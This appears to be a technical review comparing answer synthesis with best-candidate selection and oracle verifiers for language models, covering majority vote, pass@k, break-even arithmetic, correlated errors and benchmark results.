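# Synthesising an answer from several candidates versus picking the best one with a perfect verifier

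## Selecting and synthesising answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Above zero, repeated runs on the same question produce different answers, some better than others. Each complete answer, generated independently of the others, is called a candidate.

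Selection returns one of several candidate answers unchanged. In synthesis, a language model, called the synthesiser, reads several candidates and writes a new answer, which may match none of them. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) classes both as parallel sampling, one of the main ways to improve answers by using more computation at the time of answering. Researchers disagree about whether synthesis produces better answers than selection from the same candidates, and whether it could still do so if the selector never made a mistake.

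### One question, four candidates

Suppose a print shop sells 50 posters at £3 each, pays £30 for paper and gives a tenth of what remains to charity. How much does it keep? It takes in £150, has £120 left after buying paper, donates £12 and keeps £108. A model samples four candidate solutions. Two omit the donation and end at £120. One is correct throughout. The last miscalculates the takings as £160, does the remaining steps correctly and ends at £117.

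Majority vote returns the most common final answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Here it returns £120, which is wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The hypothesis fails on the posters because two candidates made the same easy omission.

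Best-of-N scores each of N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer may be a reward model, which learns from examples to rate answers, or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare them. If the scorer ranks the £108 candidate first, best-of-N returns the right answer. But scorers make mistakes. Xia and colleagues list length and formatting among the superficial features that mislead reward models.

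Oracle selection compares the candidates with the correct answer and returns one that matches, in this case £108. It requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so on most tasks it is useful only for evaluation.

In synthesis, a model receives the question and all four candidates, then writes a fifth solution. It may well write £108, but it may also follow the two candidates that agree and write £120.

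Without the correct candidate, the remaining answers are £120, £120 and £117. All are wrong, so every selector fails, including the oracle. A synthesiser could take the correct takings from one candidate and the donation step from another, and arrive at £108, which no candidate gave. It could also ignore the candidates and solve the problem itself. Farmanfarmaian (2026) points out in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* that accuracy alone does not show which route the synthesiser took.

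*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which only one of three candidates was correct. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, generated three solutions to a word problem about wolves and cougars. The correct one set up a variable for the number of cougars and solved for it. Given all three, the same model reached the right answer by a shorter route that used no variable, so it did more than copy the correct candidate.

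### What goes into a synthesis prompt

Li and colleagues' appendix prints the prompts for their method, Generative Self-Aggregation, beside those for a selection baseline, choose-from-N. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects, the synthesis prompt contains the question, the options, the text of the candidates and an instruction to "review the given solutions, and then provide a correct answer with clear reasoning". The model finishes with the letter of an option. The choose-from-N prompt supplies the same material and also begins with a review, but the model must finish with the number of one of the candidates. Only the synthesis prompt therefore lets the model give an option that no candidate chose.

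The prompt pairs for other tasks differ in much the same way. For grade-school mathematics, both prompts include an instruction to consider how consistent the candidates are, which may bias the model towards the majority answer. For open-ended conversation, where answers aren't simply right or wrong, the model writes a better response under one prompt and gives the index of the best candidate under the other.

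Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, warn the synthesiser that "any, all, or none of these solutions are correct or complete", and instruct it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. They want one model both to adopt a correct candidate when there is one and to build a correct answer when there is none. (They use the word synthesis only for the latter; here it covers any answer that a model writes after reading the candidates.) Synthesisers also tend to mention the candidates in their answers, with phrases such as "combining the best of both responses", and to copy the candidates' formatting. The prompts in *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models, forbid both.

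The candidate answers all have to fit into one prompt. Farmanfarmaian's synthesis prompts averaged 18,722 tokens when all four candidates were wrong, compared with 218 for the question alone. More candidates do not always help. In Li and colleagues' test on competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B did best with five candidates and slightly worse with more, while majority vote, which needs only the final answers, kept improving. *KARL* (2026), a study of search agents whose synthesiser reads up to 20 candidate answers, reports diminishing returns beyond 15.

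### Coverage and the oracle

Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one candidate is correct. Papers usually report it as pass@k, where k is the number of candidates. Counting successes in a single batch of k would give a noisy figure, so Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard estimator. They draw a larger number N of candidates per question, count the correct ones, $C_i$ for question i, and average this quantity over all questions:

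$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k candidates, drawn at random from the N, are all wrong. For the posters N is 4 and C is 1, so pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 50% and pass@4 is 100%.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, oracle selection scores exactly the coverage, and no other selector can score higher on the same candidates. A selector must return one of the candidates, so it can be right only when at least one of them is correct, and the oracle is right every time that happens. With graded scores, such as marks out of ten, the oracle returns the highest-scoring candidate, so again no other selector can do better. *Best-of-∞* (2025) calls the oracle selector "omniscient".

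A perfect verifier is the natural baseline for synthesis because it removes the selector's quality from the comparison. It sets an upper limit on selection, and real selectors may fall far below it. When Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears only rarely counts towards coverage, but majority voting will not select it.

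*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a selector on abstract puzzles, with five candidates per puzzle and two guesses allowed. The selector scored 57.50%, about 95% of what a perfect selector would have scored on the same candidates. For most puzzles, either most of the candidates were correct or none were, so a better selector would have gained very little. Any large improvement had to come from answers outside the existing set.

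Lucky guesses can inflate coverage. This seems a minor problem on grade-school problems, because Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct final answers and found over 90% of them valid. The risk is greater on multiple-choice tests, where four blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) drew 32 candidates per MMLU question, and 32 blind guesses would almost always include the right answer. An oracle score on such a test is therefore a poor measure of how many questions the model can work out.

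### What serves as ground truth

An oracle needs a verifier, which is anything that checks whether an answer is correct. The table uses the benchmarks in Brown and colleagues and in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026).

| Task | What counts as correct | Does the check work on a new question? |
|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT, mathematics competitions | Final answer equivalent to the answer key | No, a new question has no key |
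| GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions | Chosen option matches the answer key | No |
| CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, programming contests | Program passes hidden test cases | Only if someone has written tests |
| SWE-bench Lite, real software issues | Edited code passes the project's unit tests | Only if the tests cover the issue |
| MiniF2F, formal mathematics | The proof checker Lean accepts the proof | Yes, once someone has stated the problem formally |
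| HealthBench, medical advice | An LLM judge scores the answer against a rubric | Only with a suitable rubric, and the judge can err |

The last column shows whether the oracle is purely hypothetical. Lean mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, so anyone proving theorems in Lean can sample many proofs and keep one that passes, which is oracle selection in practice. For competition mathematics in ordinary language, the oracle needs an answer key, which exists only because somebody wrote the benchmark.

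The tests and answer keys used as ground truth also have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that could give different results for the same code on different runs. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had reference solutions that failed the tests. One grade-school problem had a wrong answer in the key, and it was the only problem in their sample that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never "solved" in 10,000 attempts. Faults that pass bad answers favour the oracle over synthesis, because the oracle can benefit from a false pass on any candidate, while a single synthesised answer has only one chance.

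Xia and colleagues note that perfect verifiers do not exist for most tasks. Creative writing, summaries, open-ended conversation and long research reports, for example, have better and worse answers but no answer key to check them against.

### From self-consistency to direct comparisons

The vocabulary comes from work before 2025, though later models have far surpassed the ones it used. Self-consistency in 2022 raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples, but it needed short final answers that a program could match. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction by asking a model to pick the response most consistent with the others. This extended voting to summaries and free-form answers, but the method still selected an existing response.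 A few months earlier, *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) had noted that a selector can do no better than the best available candidate. Its system ranked the outputs of 11 open models and passed the top three to a smaller model, which fused them into a new response. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranged models in layers, with each model reading every output of the previous layer. Its synthesiser clearly beat the same model used as a ranker that could only choose one of the candidates.

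Since 2025, researchers have compared synthesis with selection more directly. In *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues object that best-of-N discards whatever is useful in the losing candidates. In *GenSelect*, however, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model think at length before choosing one candidate, and this outperformed existing ways of scoring mathematical solutions. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) builds on that result and adds two reasons to prefer selection. Earlier work had found that synthesised answers often amount to copies of one input. Training a selector also takes fewer resources, because a developer can check every candidate once in advance, whereas each newly written answer needs a fresh check.

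How well selection compares with synthesis seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two within one system. Selection stayed competitive on search tasks, where an attempt tends to be clearly right or wrong, but fell far behind on open-ended research, where the good material was scattered across attempts.

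Synthesis can be compared with a selector that someone could deploy, such as majority vote, a reward model or an LLM judge, or with oracle selection on the same candidates. The two comparisons often give different results. Generative Self-Aggregation matched or beat choose-from-N on every benchmark that Li and colleagues reported, but stayed below the oracle on all of them.

Some studies can compare merging only with selection methods that could be deployed. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that merges lists of answers from several models. The merged lists had higher recall, the share of correct items that a list contains, than every policy of always trusting one model. The study did not compute the oracle for each question, so it does not claim that merging beats it. Recall also favours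 merging, because adding items to a list can never lower its recall. On F1, which also penalises wrong items, GPT-5.5 alone did better than the merged lists.

A fair comparison with a deployable selector also has to count the synthesiser's own call to the model. Li and colleagues gave majority vote four candidates and the synthesiser three, so that each method used four calls. Comparing synthesis with the oracle shows whether a better selector could catch up, because no selector can beat the oracle on the same candidates.

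## What theory says about beating a perfect selector

When answers are scored as right or wrong, a perfect selector fails only on questions where every candidate is wrong. A synthesiser beats it only if it answers more of those questions correctly than it gets wrong among the other questions, despite having a correct candidate.

### The break-even condition

A set of candidates is all-wrong if none of them is correct. Let $P_0$ be the share of questions with an all-wrong set. The recovery rate, $r$, is how often the synthesiser is right on those questions. The retention rate, $k$, is how often it is right on the others, where at least one candidate is correct. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the k in pass@k.)

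The oracle scores $1-P_0$. The synthesiser scores $P_0 r + (1-P_0)k$, so it wins only if

$$P_0\,r > (1-P_0)(1-k).$$

The left side is the share of all questions that the synthesiser rescues, and the right side is the share that it spoils. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports a direct measurement of about 1% for the left side. At that rate, a synthesiser that spoils more than 1% of questions scores below the oracle.

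Take four independent candidates, each right half the time. All four are wrong with probability $0.5^4$, so $P_0$ is 0.0625 and the oracle scores 93.75%. Suppose the synthesiser retains 90% of the questions that have a correct candidate. Solving the condition for $r$ gives

$$r > \frac{(1-k)(1-P_0)}{P_0} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9375}{0.0625} = 1.5,$$

which is impossible, since no rate exceeds 1. Even with perfect recovery this synthesiser would score only 90.6%. With a recovery rate of 20%, it would need to retain more than 98.7% to win.

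Extra independent candidates make the task harder. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) works through a case with 16 candidates, each right 30% of the time. Coverage (the share of questions with at least one right candidate) is 99.7%, so a synthesiser that got more than about one in 300 of those questions wrong would lose to the oracle even if it answered all the others correctly. Majority vote scores only 23.1%, because one wrong answer is more common than the right one. A mediocre synthesiser could therefore beat voting by a wide margin and still lose to the oracle.

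As the number of candidates grows, majority vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, as *Best-of-∞* shows. Coverage, which is the accuracy of a perfect selector, approaches the share of questions that the model has any chance of getting right. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) calls this limit trivial.

### When candidates fail together

Candidates from one model are rarely independent. They share training data and habits, and some questions are simply harder than others. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple law for such dependence, the common shock. Each candidate fails with probability $\varepsilon$. With probability $\rho$, a single random draw decides the outcome for all N candidates, so they all succeed or all fail. Otherwise each candidate gets its own draw. The correlation between any two candidates is then exactly $\rho$, and the share of all-wrong sets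 is

$$P_0 = \rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\varepsilon^N.$$

With four candidates, a failure rate of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all four fail is 0.25 + 0.03125, or about 0.281. At 90% retention, the required recovery rate is then 0.256, compared with an impossible 1.5 when failures are independent.

The target is easier because the oracle's score has dropped from 93.75% to 71.9%, even though each candidate is as accurate as before. A synthesiser with a recovery rate of 30% would now score 73.1% and beat the oracle, but it would still score far below an oracle with independent candidates. Beating the oracle may therefore reflect a poor set of candidates more than a good synthesiser.

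Anchan and Sen developed their model to compare several samples with one longer attempt. Their selector can be right only if some sample is right, so it has a retention rate but no recovery rate. They state the common shock as an assumption and prove that pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how often samples fail together. For a step with a 5.5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12, a majority vote over very many samples would still fail 0.7% of the time under the common shock. Under other distributions with the same failure rate and correlation, the vote could fail up to 3.1% of the time.

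*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one such alternative, the beta-binomial model. Success rates vary smoothly across questions, and the candidates for a question are independent once its rate is fixed. With the same average and correlation as before, four candidates are all wrong 27.3% of the time, almost the same as under the common shock. With 16 candidates, the figure falls to 14.0%, but under the common shock it is still 25.0% because extra samples cannot undo a shared failure. The recovery rate needed to beat the oracle is then 30% under the common shock and 61% under the beta-binomial model.

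### Why shared errors make recovery harder

So far the recovery rate has been a free choice. In practice, whatever made every candidate fail may also make the synthesiser fail.

Suppose the synthesiser is the same model that wrote the candidates, and that it ignores them and tries again when all of them are wrong. In the common-shock model, if all four answers are wrong, the probability that a shock occurred is 0.25/0.281, or 89%. If the shock also affects the new attempt, that attempt can succeed only in the remaining 11% of cases, and then only half the time, so the synthesiser's recovery rate is 5.6%, below the 25.6% it needs.

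| Model of dependence | Candidates | All-wrong sets | Recovery needed at 90% retention | Recovery from one more attempt by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 6.3% | 150% (impossible) | 50% |
| Common shock | 4 | 28.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% |
| Beta-binomial | 4 | 27.3% | 26.6% | 10% |
| Common shock | 16 | 25.0% | 30.0% | about 0% |
| Beta-binomial | 16 | 14.0% | 61.5% | 2.9% |

The last column falls short in every row for a general reason. A synthesiser that merely tries again rescues only the questions where the first N attempts fail and the next one succeeds. Their share is exactly the coverage that one more candidate would add, so even with perfect retention the synthesiser can at best match an oracle with N + 1 candidates. To do better, it has to extract something useful from wrong answers or use information that the model behind the candidates lacked.

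Wrong answers are useful when their mistakes are in different places. In the poster example, one candidate had the right takings and another had the donation step. If all the candidates make the same mistake, a reader has nothing to combine. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) expresses this by counting "effective channels", meaning independent sources of relevant information. Two nearly identical lines of reasoning count as one channel, although they require two model calls.

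Repetition may also do harm. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models a reader who keeps a count for each possible answer and adds one for every peer who gives it. Suppose the reader starts with two counts for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so its belief in the right answer is 50%. Four wrong candidates bring the total to eight and cut that belief to 25%. The paper's theorem is that if the peers are on average as well informed as the reader, the expected belief after reading them equals the belief before. The reader's gains on mostly correct sets are then offset by losses on mostly wrong ones, and counting repeated answers causes both high retention and low recovery. Anchan and Sen note that the theorem is about belief and doesn't determine the accuracy of the final answers.

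In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) deliberately created something close to a common shock. The synthesiser had three slots for candidate answers, and Kim either put the same answer in all three or showed it once and marked the other two empty. On 200 questions from the FRAMES benchmark, repetition lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 38.8% with answers from weaker models, and raised it from 55.3% to 58.7% with answers from stronger models. The synthesiser seems to give an answer more weight when it appears more often, which helps only if the answer tends to be right. But Kim's averages mix right and wrong candidates, so they don't isolate recovery. Farmanfarmaian isolated it and found that a small model recovered the right answer in 15.5% of sets where every candidate was wrong, compared with 27.7% when it solved the same problems without seeing the candidates.

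A stronger synthesiser might not be affected by the shock. If it recovered half of the all-wrong sets in the four-candidate example, it would score 78.8% against the oracle's 71.9%. But it might do just as well without the candidates, so a test should also measure its score alone. A different model may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

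### Graded scores

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a synthesiser cannot improve on a correct candidate. Under graded scoring, even the best candidate usually falls short of full marks, so the synthesiser can gain on almost any question. It beats the perfect selector if its total gains over the best candidate across all questions exceed its total losses.

Consider the question of which countries border Switzerland. There are five: Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein. Four candidates each list four countries:

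- France, Germany, Italy, Belgium
- France, Germany, Austria, Slovenia
- France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg
- France, Germany, Austria, Hungary

Each candidate list has three correct countries and one wrong one. Recall is the share of the five correct countries that a list includes, precision is the share of the list that is correct, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Every candidate scores the same, so selecting with the oracle is no better than picking one at random.

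| Answer | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single candidate | 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% | 0.667 |
| Union of the first two | 4 | 2 | 80% | 67% | 0.727 |
| Union of the first three | 4 | 3 | 80% | 57% | 0.667 |
| Union of all four | 4 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 0.615 |
| Countries that at least two candidates name | 4 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 0.889 |

Merging two lists gives higher recall and F1 than any single candidate, although precision drops. The third and fourth lists add only mistakes, and the union of all four has a lower F1 than any single candidate. Adding items raises F1 only if the share of correct items among them exceeds half the current F1. Starting from one candidate, that threshold is one in three. Adding Austria and Slovenia together exceeds it, but adding Luxembourg alone does not.

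The last row does best because the mistakes in this example are independent while the correct items recur. If all four candidates had listed Belgium, the same rule would have kept it. With only the first two lists, the rule would have dropped Italy and Austria along with the errors, since each appears only once. No merging rule can produce Liechtenstein, because no candidate names it. A synthesiser could add it from its own knowledge, which would be recovery of a single item.

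*Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* defines selection lift as the oracle's score minus that of the best single model. It defines fusion lift as the combined answer's score minus the oracle's, which can be positive or negative. For right-or-wrong scoring, fusion lift is the difference between the two sides of the break-even condition. The paper calls the limit on selectors the "judge ceiling". If a combined answer scores above it, tuning a judge cannot close the gap.

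Whether fusion lift can be positive depends partly on the metric. The paper sorts the four kinds of biomedical question in the BioASQ competition as follows.

| Question type | What earns credit | Can a combination beat the best candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The correct label | Not if it must use a label that some candidate gave |
| Summary | Word overlap with the closest of several reference texts | Not if it must return one candidate's text; a newly written summary could |
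| Single fact | A match between the top answer, with its synonyms, and the accepted names | Yes, because pooled synonyms give more chances to match |
| List, scored by recall | Each correct item included | Yes |
| List, scored by F1 | Correct items, with a penalty for wrong ones | Only if the added items are right often enough |

The restriction in the first two rows doesn't apply to a synthesiser. On a yes-or-no question, if every candidate is wrong, they all give the same answer, so the synthesiser can beat the oracle only by contradicting all of them. It can do this, but it needs a good reason.

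The merged lists fit this analysis. On the 2025 test they gained a little recall (0.653 against 0.644 for the best single model) and lost more precision (0.653 against GPT-5.5's 0.707). That test did not support the prediction for single facts, as the merging system scored 0.701, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Some gains from fusion are also suspect, however large, because a metric that accepts any match from a pooled set rewards hedging, and a reader who needs one name gains little from a longer set of guesses.

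### How luck inflates the oracle

The oracle gives a lucky guess the same credit as an answer that the model worked out. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) offers a simple account of guessing in which a language model works out the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. In this simplified account, if the model's accuracy on a four-option test is 70%, K must be 60%, and lucky guesses supply the other 10 points, or one in seven of its correct answers.

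If the model guesses afresh on each attempt, coverage is 87.3% with four attempts per question and 99.6% with 16, though the model still knows only 60% of the answers. A synthesiser that draws on the same knowledge cannot tell which guesses are correct, so it stays at about 70%. The four-candidate oracle's apparent 17-point lead comes entirely from lucky guesses.

Whether luck matters depends on the verifier. A proof that Lean accepts is valid however the model found it. But a verifier that checks only the final answer inflates the oracle's score when that answer is easy to reach by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of questions that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and as k grows, the weight shifts to the lowest thresholds, which count even questions that the model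 almost always fails.

An oracle that picks among finished answers benefits more from luck when it has more answers to choose from. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of oracle from one that picks a model before seeing its answer. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. An oracle that knew every model's true success rate on each question, and picked a model before it answered, would score 88.8%. Picking among finished answers gave 91.7% with one attempt per model and 95.2% with ten. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, picking from ten attempts per model gave 100%, but random guessing would also come close to 100% with the same 210 attempts per question.

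Even the oracle that picks in advance is hard to measure fairly. Researchers have to estimate each model's success rate from a few attempts, and the model with the highest average on a question has probably been lucky. For L equally good models, with G attempts each and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per attempt, the overstatement is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log L}{G}}.$$

The oracle's overstatement of quality grows by about 41% when the number of options rises from 4 to 16, and halves with four times as many attempts. Fowler and colleagues found that the uncorrected oracle overstated quality by 1.2% on average, but on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench the correction lowered its score from 53.6% to 49.1%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect for an oracle that picks how many samples should vote on each question. When the oracle chose using half of the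 samples and was scored on the other half, it lost 2.2 points on one model and 2.6 on another. A rougher check on pools of 32 samples, which also let the oracle choose a vote over the whole pool, put the overstatement at 4 to 5 points.

Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, call an oracle over many options "a multiple-comparisons trap". Their options are layer programs, which run the same model but skip or repeat some of its layers. On abstract puzzles, two thirds of the programs their search had marked as valid failed when the answer choices appeared in a different order.

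Their remedy is a transferable oracle, which samples every option a second time, independently, and gives credit only if the same option is right in both draws. For partly trained models, the ordinary hindsight oracle scored 16 to 26 points higher than this stricter one. After the later stages of training, which make a model's answers more consistent, the gap was 4 to 10 points. The transferable oracle still beat the standard way of running the model by 18 to 24 points on one family of models, OLMo-3, so there was real room for improvement.

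Štefánik and colleagues describe the transferable oracle as a conservative floor, since an option that is right 80% of the time is right in both draws only 64% of the time. That holds for a single reliable option, but one of many unreliable options can still pass by luck. If eleven guessers answer a four-choice question at random, at least one is right 96% of the time, and at least one is right in both draws 51% of the time. The test also needs options that can be identified from one draw to the next, such as different models or prompts. Four samples from one model don't qualify, because there is no "third candidate" to draw again, so Cover@τ suits them better.

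Synthesis can also produce the correct answer by luck, though it gets only one draw. On a four-option test, random guessing recovers the correct answer in 25% of sets where every candidate is wrong, almost the 25.6% that the common-shock example required. A recovery rate on multiple-choice questions therefore means little without a comparison to chance.

### What the models leave out

The break-even condition follows from arithmetic and holds for any synthesiser. A retention rate measured on one set of questions may not hold for another, however, because retention depends on how many candidates are right. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) tracked individual rubric items from three candidate reports into a synthesised one. The synthesis covered 99.1% of the items that all three candidates covered, 85.7% of those that two covered and 51.1% of those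 that only one covered. It also added 2.3% of the items that no candidate covered.

Those percentages amount to 302 items lost and 21 gained, out of 3,519. The synthesis clearly does worse than a hypothetical selector that picks the best candidate separately for each item. But a real selector has to return one whole report and leave out whatever appears only in the other two, so the synthesis could still beat the best single report. For graded answers, whether synthesis can beat a perfect selector depends on whether the selector chooses by item or by report.

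Correlation between candidates changes retention as well as $P_0$. Under the common shock, more sets are unanimous, and a synthesiser rarely gives a wrong answer when every candidate is correct. The worked example holds retention at 90% as the correlation rises, so it slightly understates how well synthesis performs.

Some models rule out a win over the oracle from the start. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, write the quality of a team's output as

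$$Q = s\,O + (1-s)\,M,$$

where O is the expected quality of the best candidate, M is the average quality and s, between 0 and 1, is the skill of the selector. They assume that synthesis blends the candidates and so has an s of about zero, which puts it at the average. On an all-wrong set both O and M are zero, so the formula allows no recovery at all.

Synthesis did poorly in their experiment. On 42 tasks, a panel of LLM judges never preferred the synthesised answer to a single strong model's answer, while answers selected by judges won 81% of their comparisons with the same baseline. Win rates fell by 53% to 67% when judges who had taken no part in the selection graded the answers, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same. These results count against one way of synthesising. They don't show that synthesis is always averaging, and the translation results later in this report include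 scores above the oracle.

The models also ignore the resources needed for the oracle's judgement and for reading the candidates. They describe a single round of synthesis, whereas some systems feed synthesised answers back in as new candidates. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tried this with two small models, and over repeated rounds their accuracy never rose above the coverage of the first four candidates. The paper describes that coverage as an upper bound, but the break-even condition does not imply this, since a synthesiser with enough recovery in each round would exceed it.

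## Benchmark results on questions with one right answer

On mathematics and other questions with one right answer, synthesis usually beats majority vote by a few percentage points but usually does worse than picking with a perfect verifier. When every candidate is wrong, the synthesisers tested so far produce the right answer only a few per cent of the time. They also get many questions wrong despite having a correct candidate, and the answers they correct seldom make up for these errors.

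### Prompting an untrained model

Li and colleagues' Generative Self-Aggregation is a prompting method that requires no training. They sampled three candidates per question from the open model Gemma 2 9B, then had the same model read them and write a new solution. On the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set, synthesis scored 89.6%, majority vote over the same candidates scored 88.5%, and the oracle scored 92.5%. Synthesis solved 15 more problems than majority vote and 38 fewer than the oracle.

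The lead over majority vote depended on what made the candidates differ. It was 1.1 points in this test, where they differed only through random sampling, and fell to 0.4 when Li and colleagues used differently worded prompts instead. When they asked for solutions in different languages, majority vote won by 89.8% to 89.3%, perhaps because errors made in different languages coincide less often.

On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, synthesis from three candidates beat majority vote over four by 1.3 to 1.8 points for all four models Li and colleagues tested. A perfect verifier scored between 50% and 63%, which was 14 to 26 points above synthesis. But much of that gap may be luck, because GPQA questions have four options and three random guesses include the right one 58% of the time.

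Li and colleagues also compared synthesis with choose-from-N, in which the same model picks one of the candidates. They grouped Llama 3 8B's results on GPQA and a set of short programming problems by how many of the three candidates were correct. With three correct candidates, both methods were consistently right. With two, synthesis was slightly ahead, and its advantage grew when only one was correct. With none, synthesis still solved some questions. On GPQA, though, three wrong candidates rule out at least one option, so a model that rejected them all and guessed among the other options would be right at least a third of the time.

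Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training teaches a model to write answers but not to judge them, so it should do better by writing a new answer than by choosing one. GPT-4o mini's results on GPQA fit this account. It scored 38.4% when it chose among three candidates and 41.1% when it answered once at temperature zero.

Small models are often bad at both synthesising an answer and picking the best candidate. In *CoT-based Synthesizer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, without further training, five candidates at a time from each of seven models. Its syntheses averaged 84.1% on GSM8K, below both a single answer (85.9%) and majority vote (88.4%). In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen 2.5 3B to read five candidates and give a final answer. It averaged 28.7% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared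 with 45.5% for a single candidate.

A model's size seems to matter more than its mathematical skill in determining whether synthesis beats majority vote. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, define the refinement gap as the accuracy of synthesis minus that of majority vote on the same candidates. They measured it for models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and found larger gaps from about 14 billion parameters upwards. A 7B reasoning model that solved 54.4% of the 2024 problems in a single attempt still had a slightly negative average gap. The threshold is rough, since an untrained Qwen2.5-14B scored 16.0% on the same competition by synthesis and 17.5% by voting.

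### Imitating a stronger model's rewrites

One way to improve a small synthesiser is to have it imitate answers that a larger model wrote after reading the same kind of candidates. Zhang and colleagues built such a training set from 12,000 competition problems:

1. Llama 3 8B writes several candidates for each problem.
2. Llama 3.1 70B reads the candidates and writes a synthesised answer, with around 50 tries per set.
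3. A filter keeps only the syntheses whose final answer matches the answer key.
4. For all-wrong sets, where the larger model often fails, a repair prompt tells it that every candidate is wrong and asks it to reflect on the errors. The same filter then applies.

They trained another copy of Llama 3 8B, called Synthesizer-8B, on the resulting 295,000 examples. The larger model rarely succeeds unaided when every candidate is wrong, so without the repair step, few training examples would show an answer that differs from every candidate.

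On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Synthesizer-8B read five candidates from each of the seven models and averaged 62.6% accuracy. Majority vote averaged 60.8%, and the same model without the training averaged 57.5%. The paper's headline gains of 11.8 points for Llama 3 8B and 10.3 for GPT-4o are measured against a single answer. The gains over majority vote are 3.6 and 4.1 points, and majority vote did better than Synthesizer-8B on candidates from Llama 3.1 8B.

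Zhang and colleagues also raised the number of candidates from five to 25. These were too many for one prompt, so the synthesiser processed them in groups of five and then combined the resulting syntheses. Synthesis and majority vote kept improving, but best-of-N with a reward model got worse, because more candidates meant more chances for the reward model to give a wrong answer the highest score.

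Wang and colleagues' method, Generative Self-Refinement, trains one model both to solve problems directly and to synthesise a solution from several candidates. Qwen2.5-7B writes four candidates per problem, and a larger teacher model reads them and writes a better solution. Wang and colleagues keep sets in which every candidate is wrong or the candidates strongly disagree, because voting and ranking are of little use there. The student model trains on 184,000 of the teacher's rewrites and 184,000 direct solutions.

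After training, synthesis scored 66.0% on AIME 2024. Majority vote over the same four candidates scored 60.0%, and adding a fifth candidate to match the synthesiser's extra call raised that to only 60.7%. The best reward model reached 62.1%. Across five mathematics benchmarks, synthesis averaged 73.6% and majority vote 70.5%. Before training, both had averaged 39.4%. Most of the overall rise came from better candidates, since the accuracy of a single answer on AIME 2024 rose from 13.2% to 50.1%.

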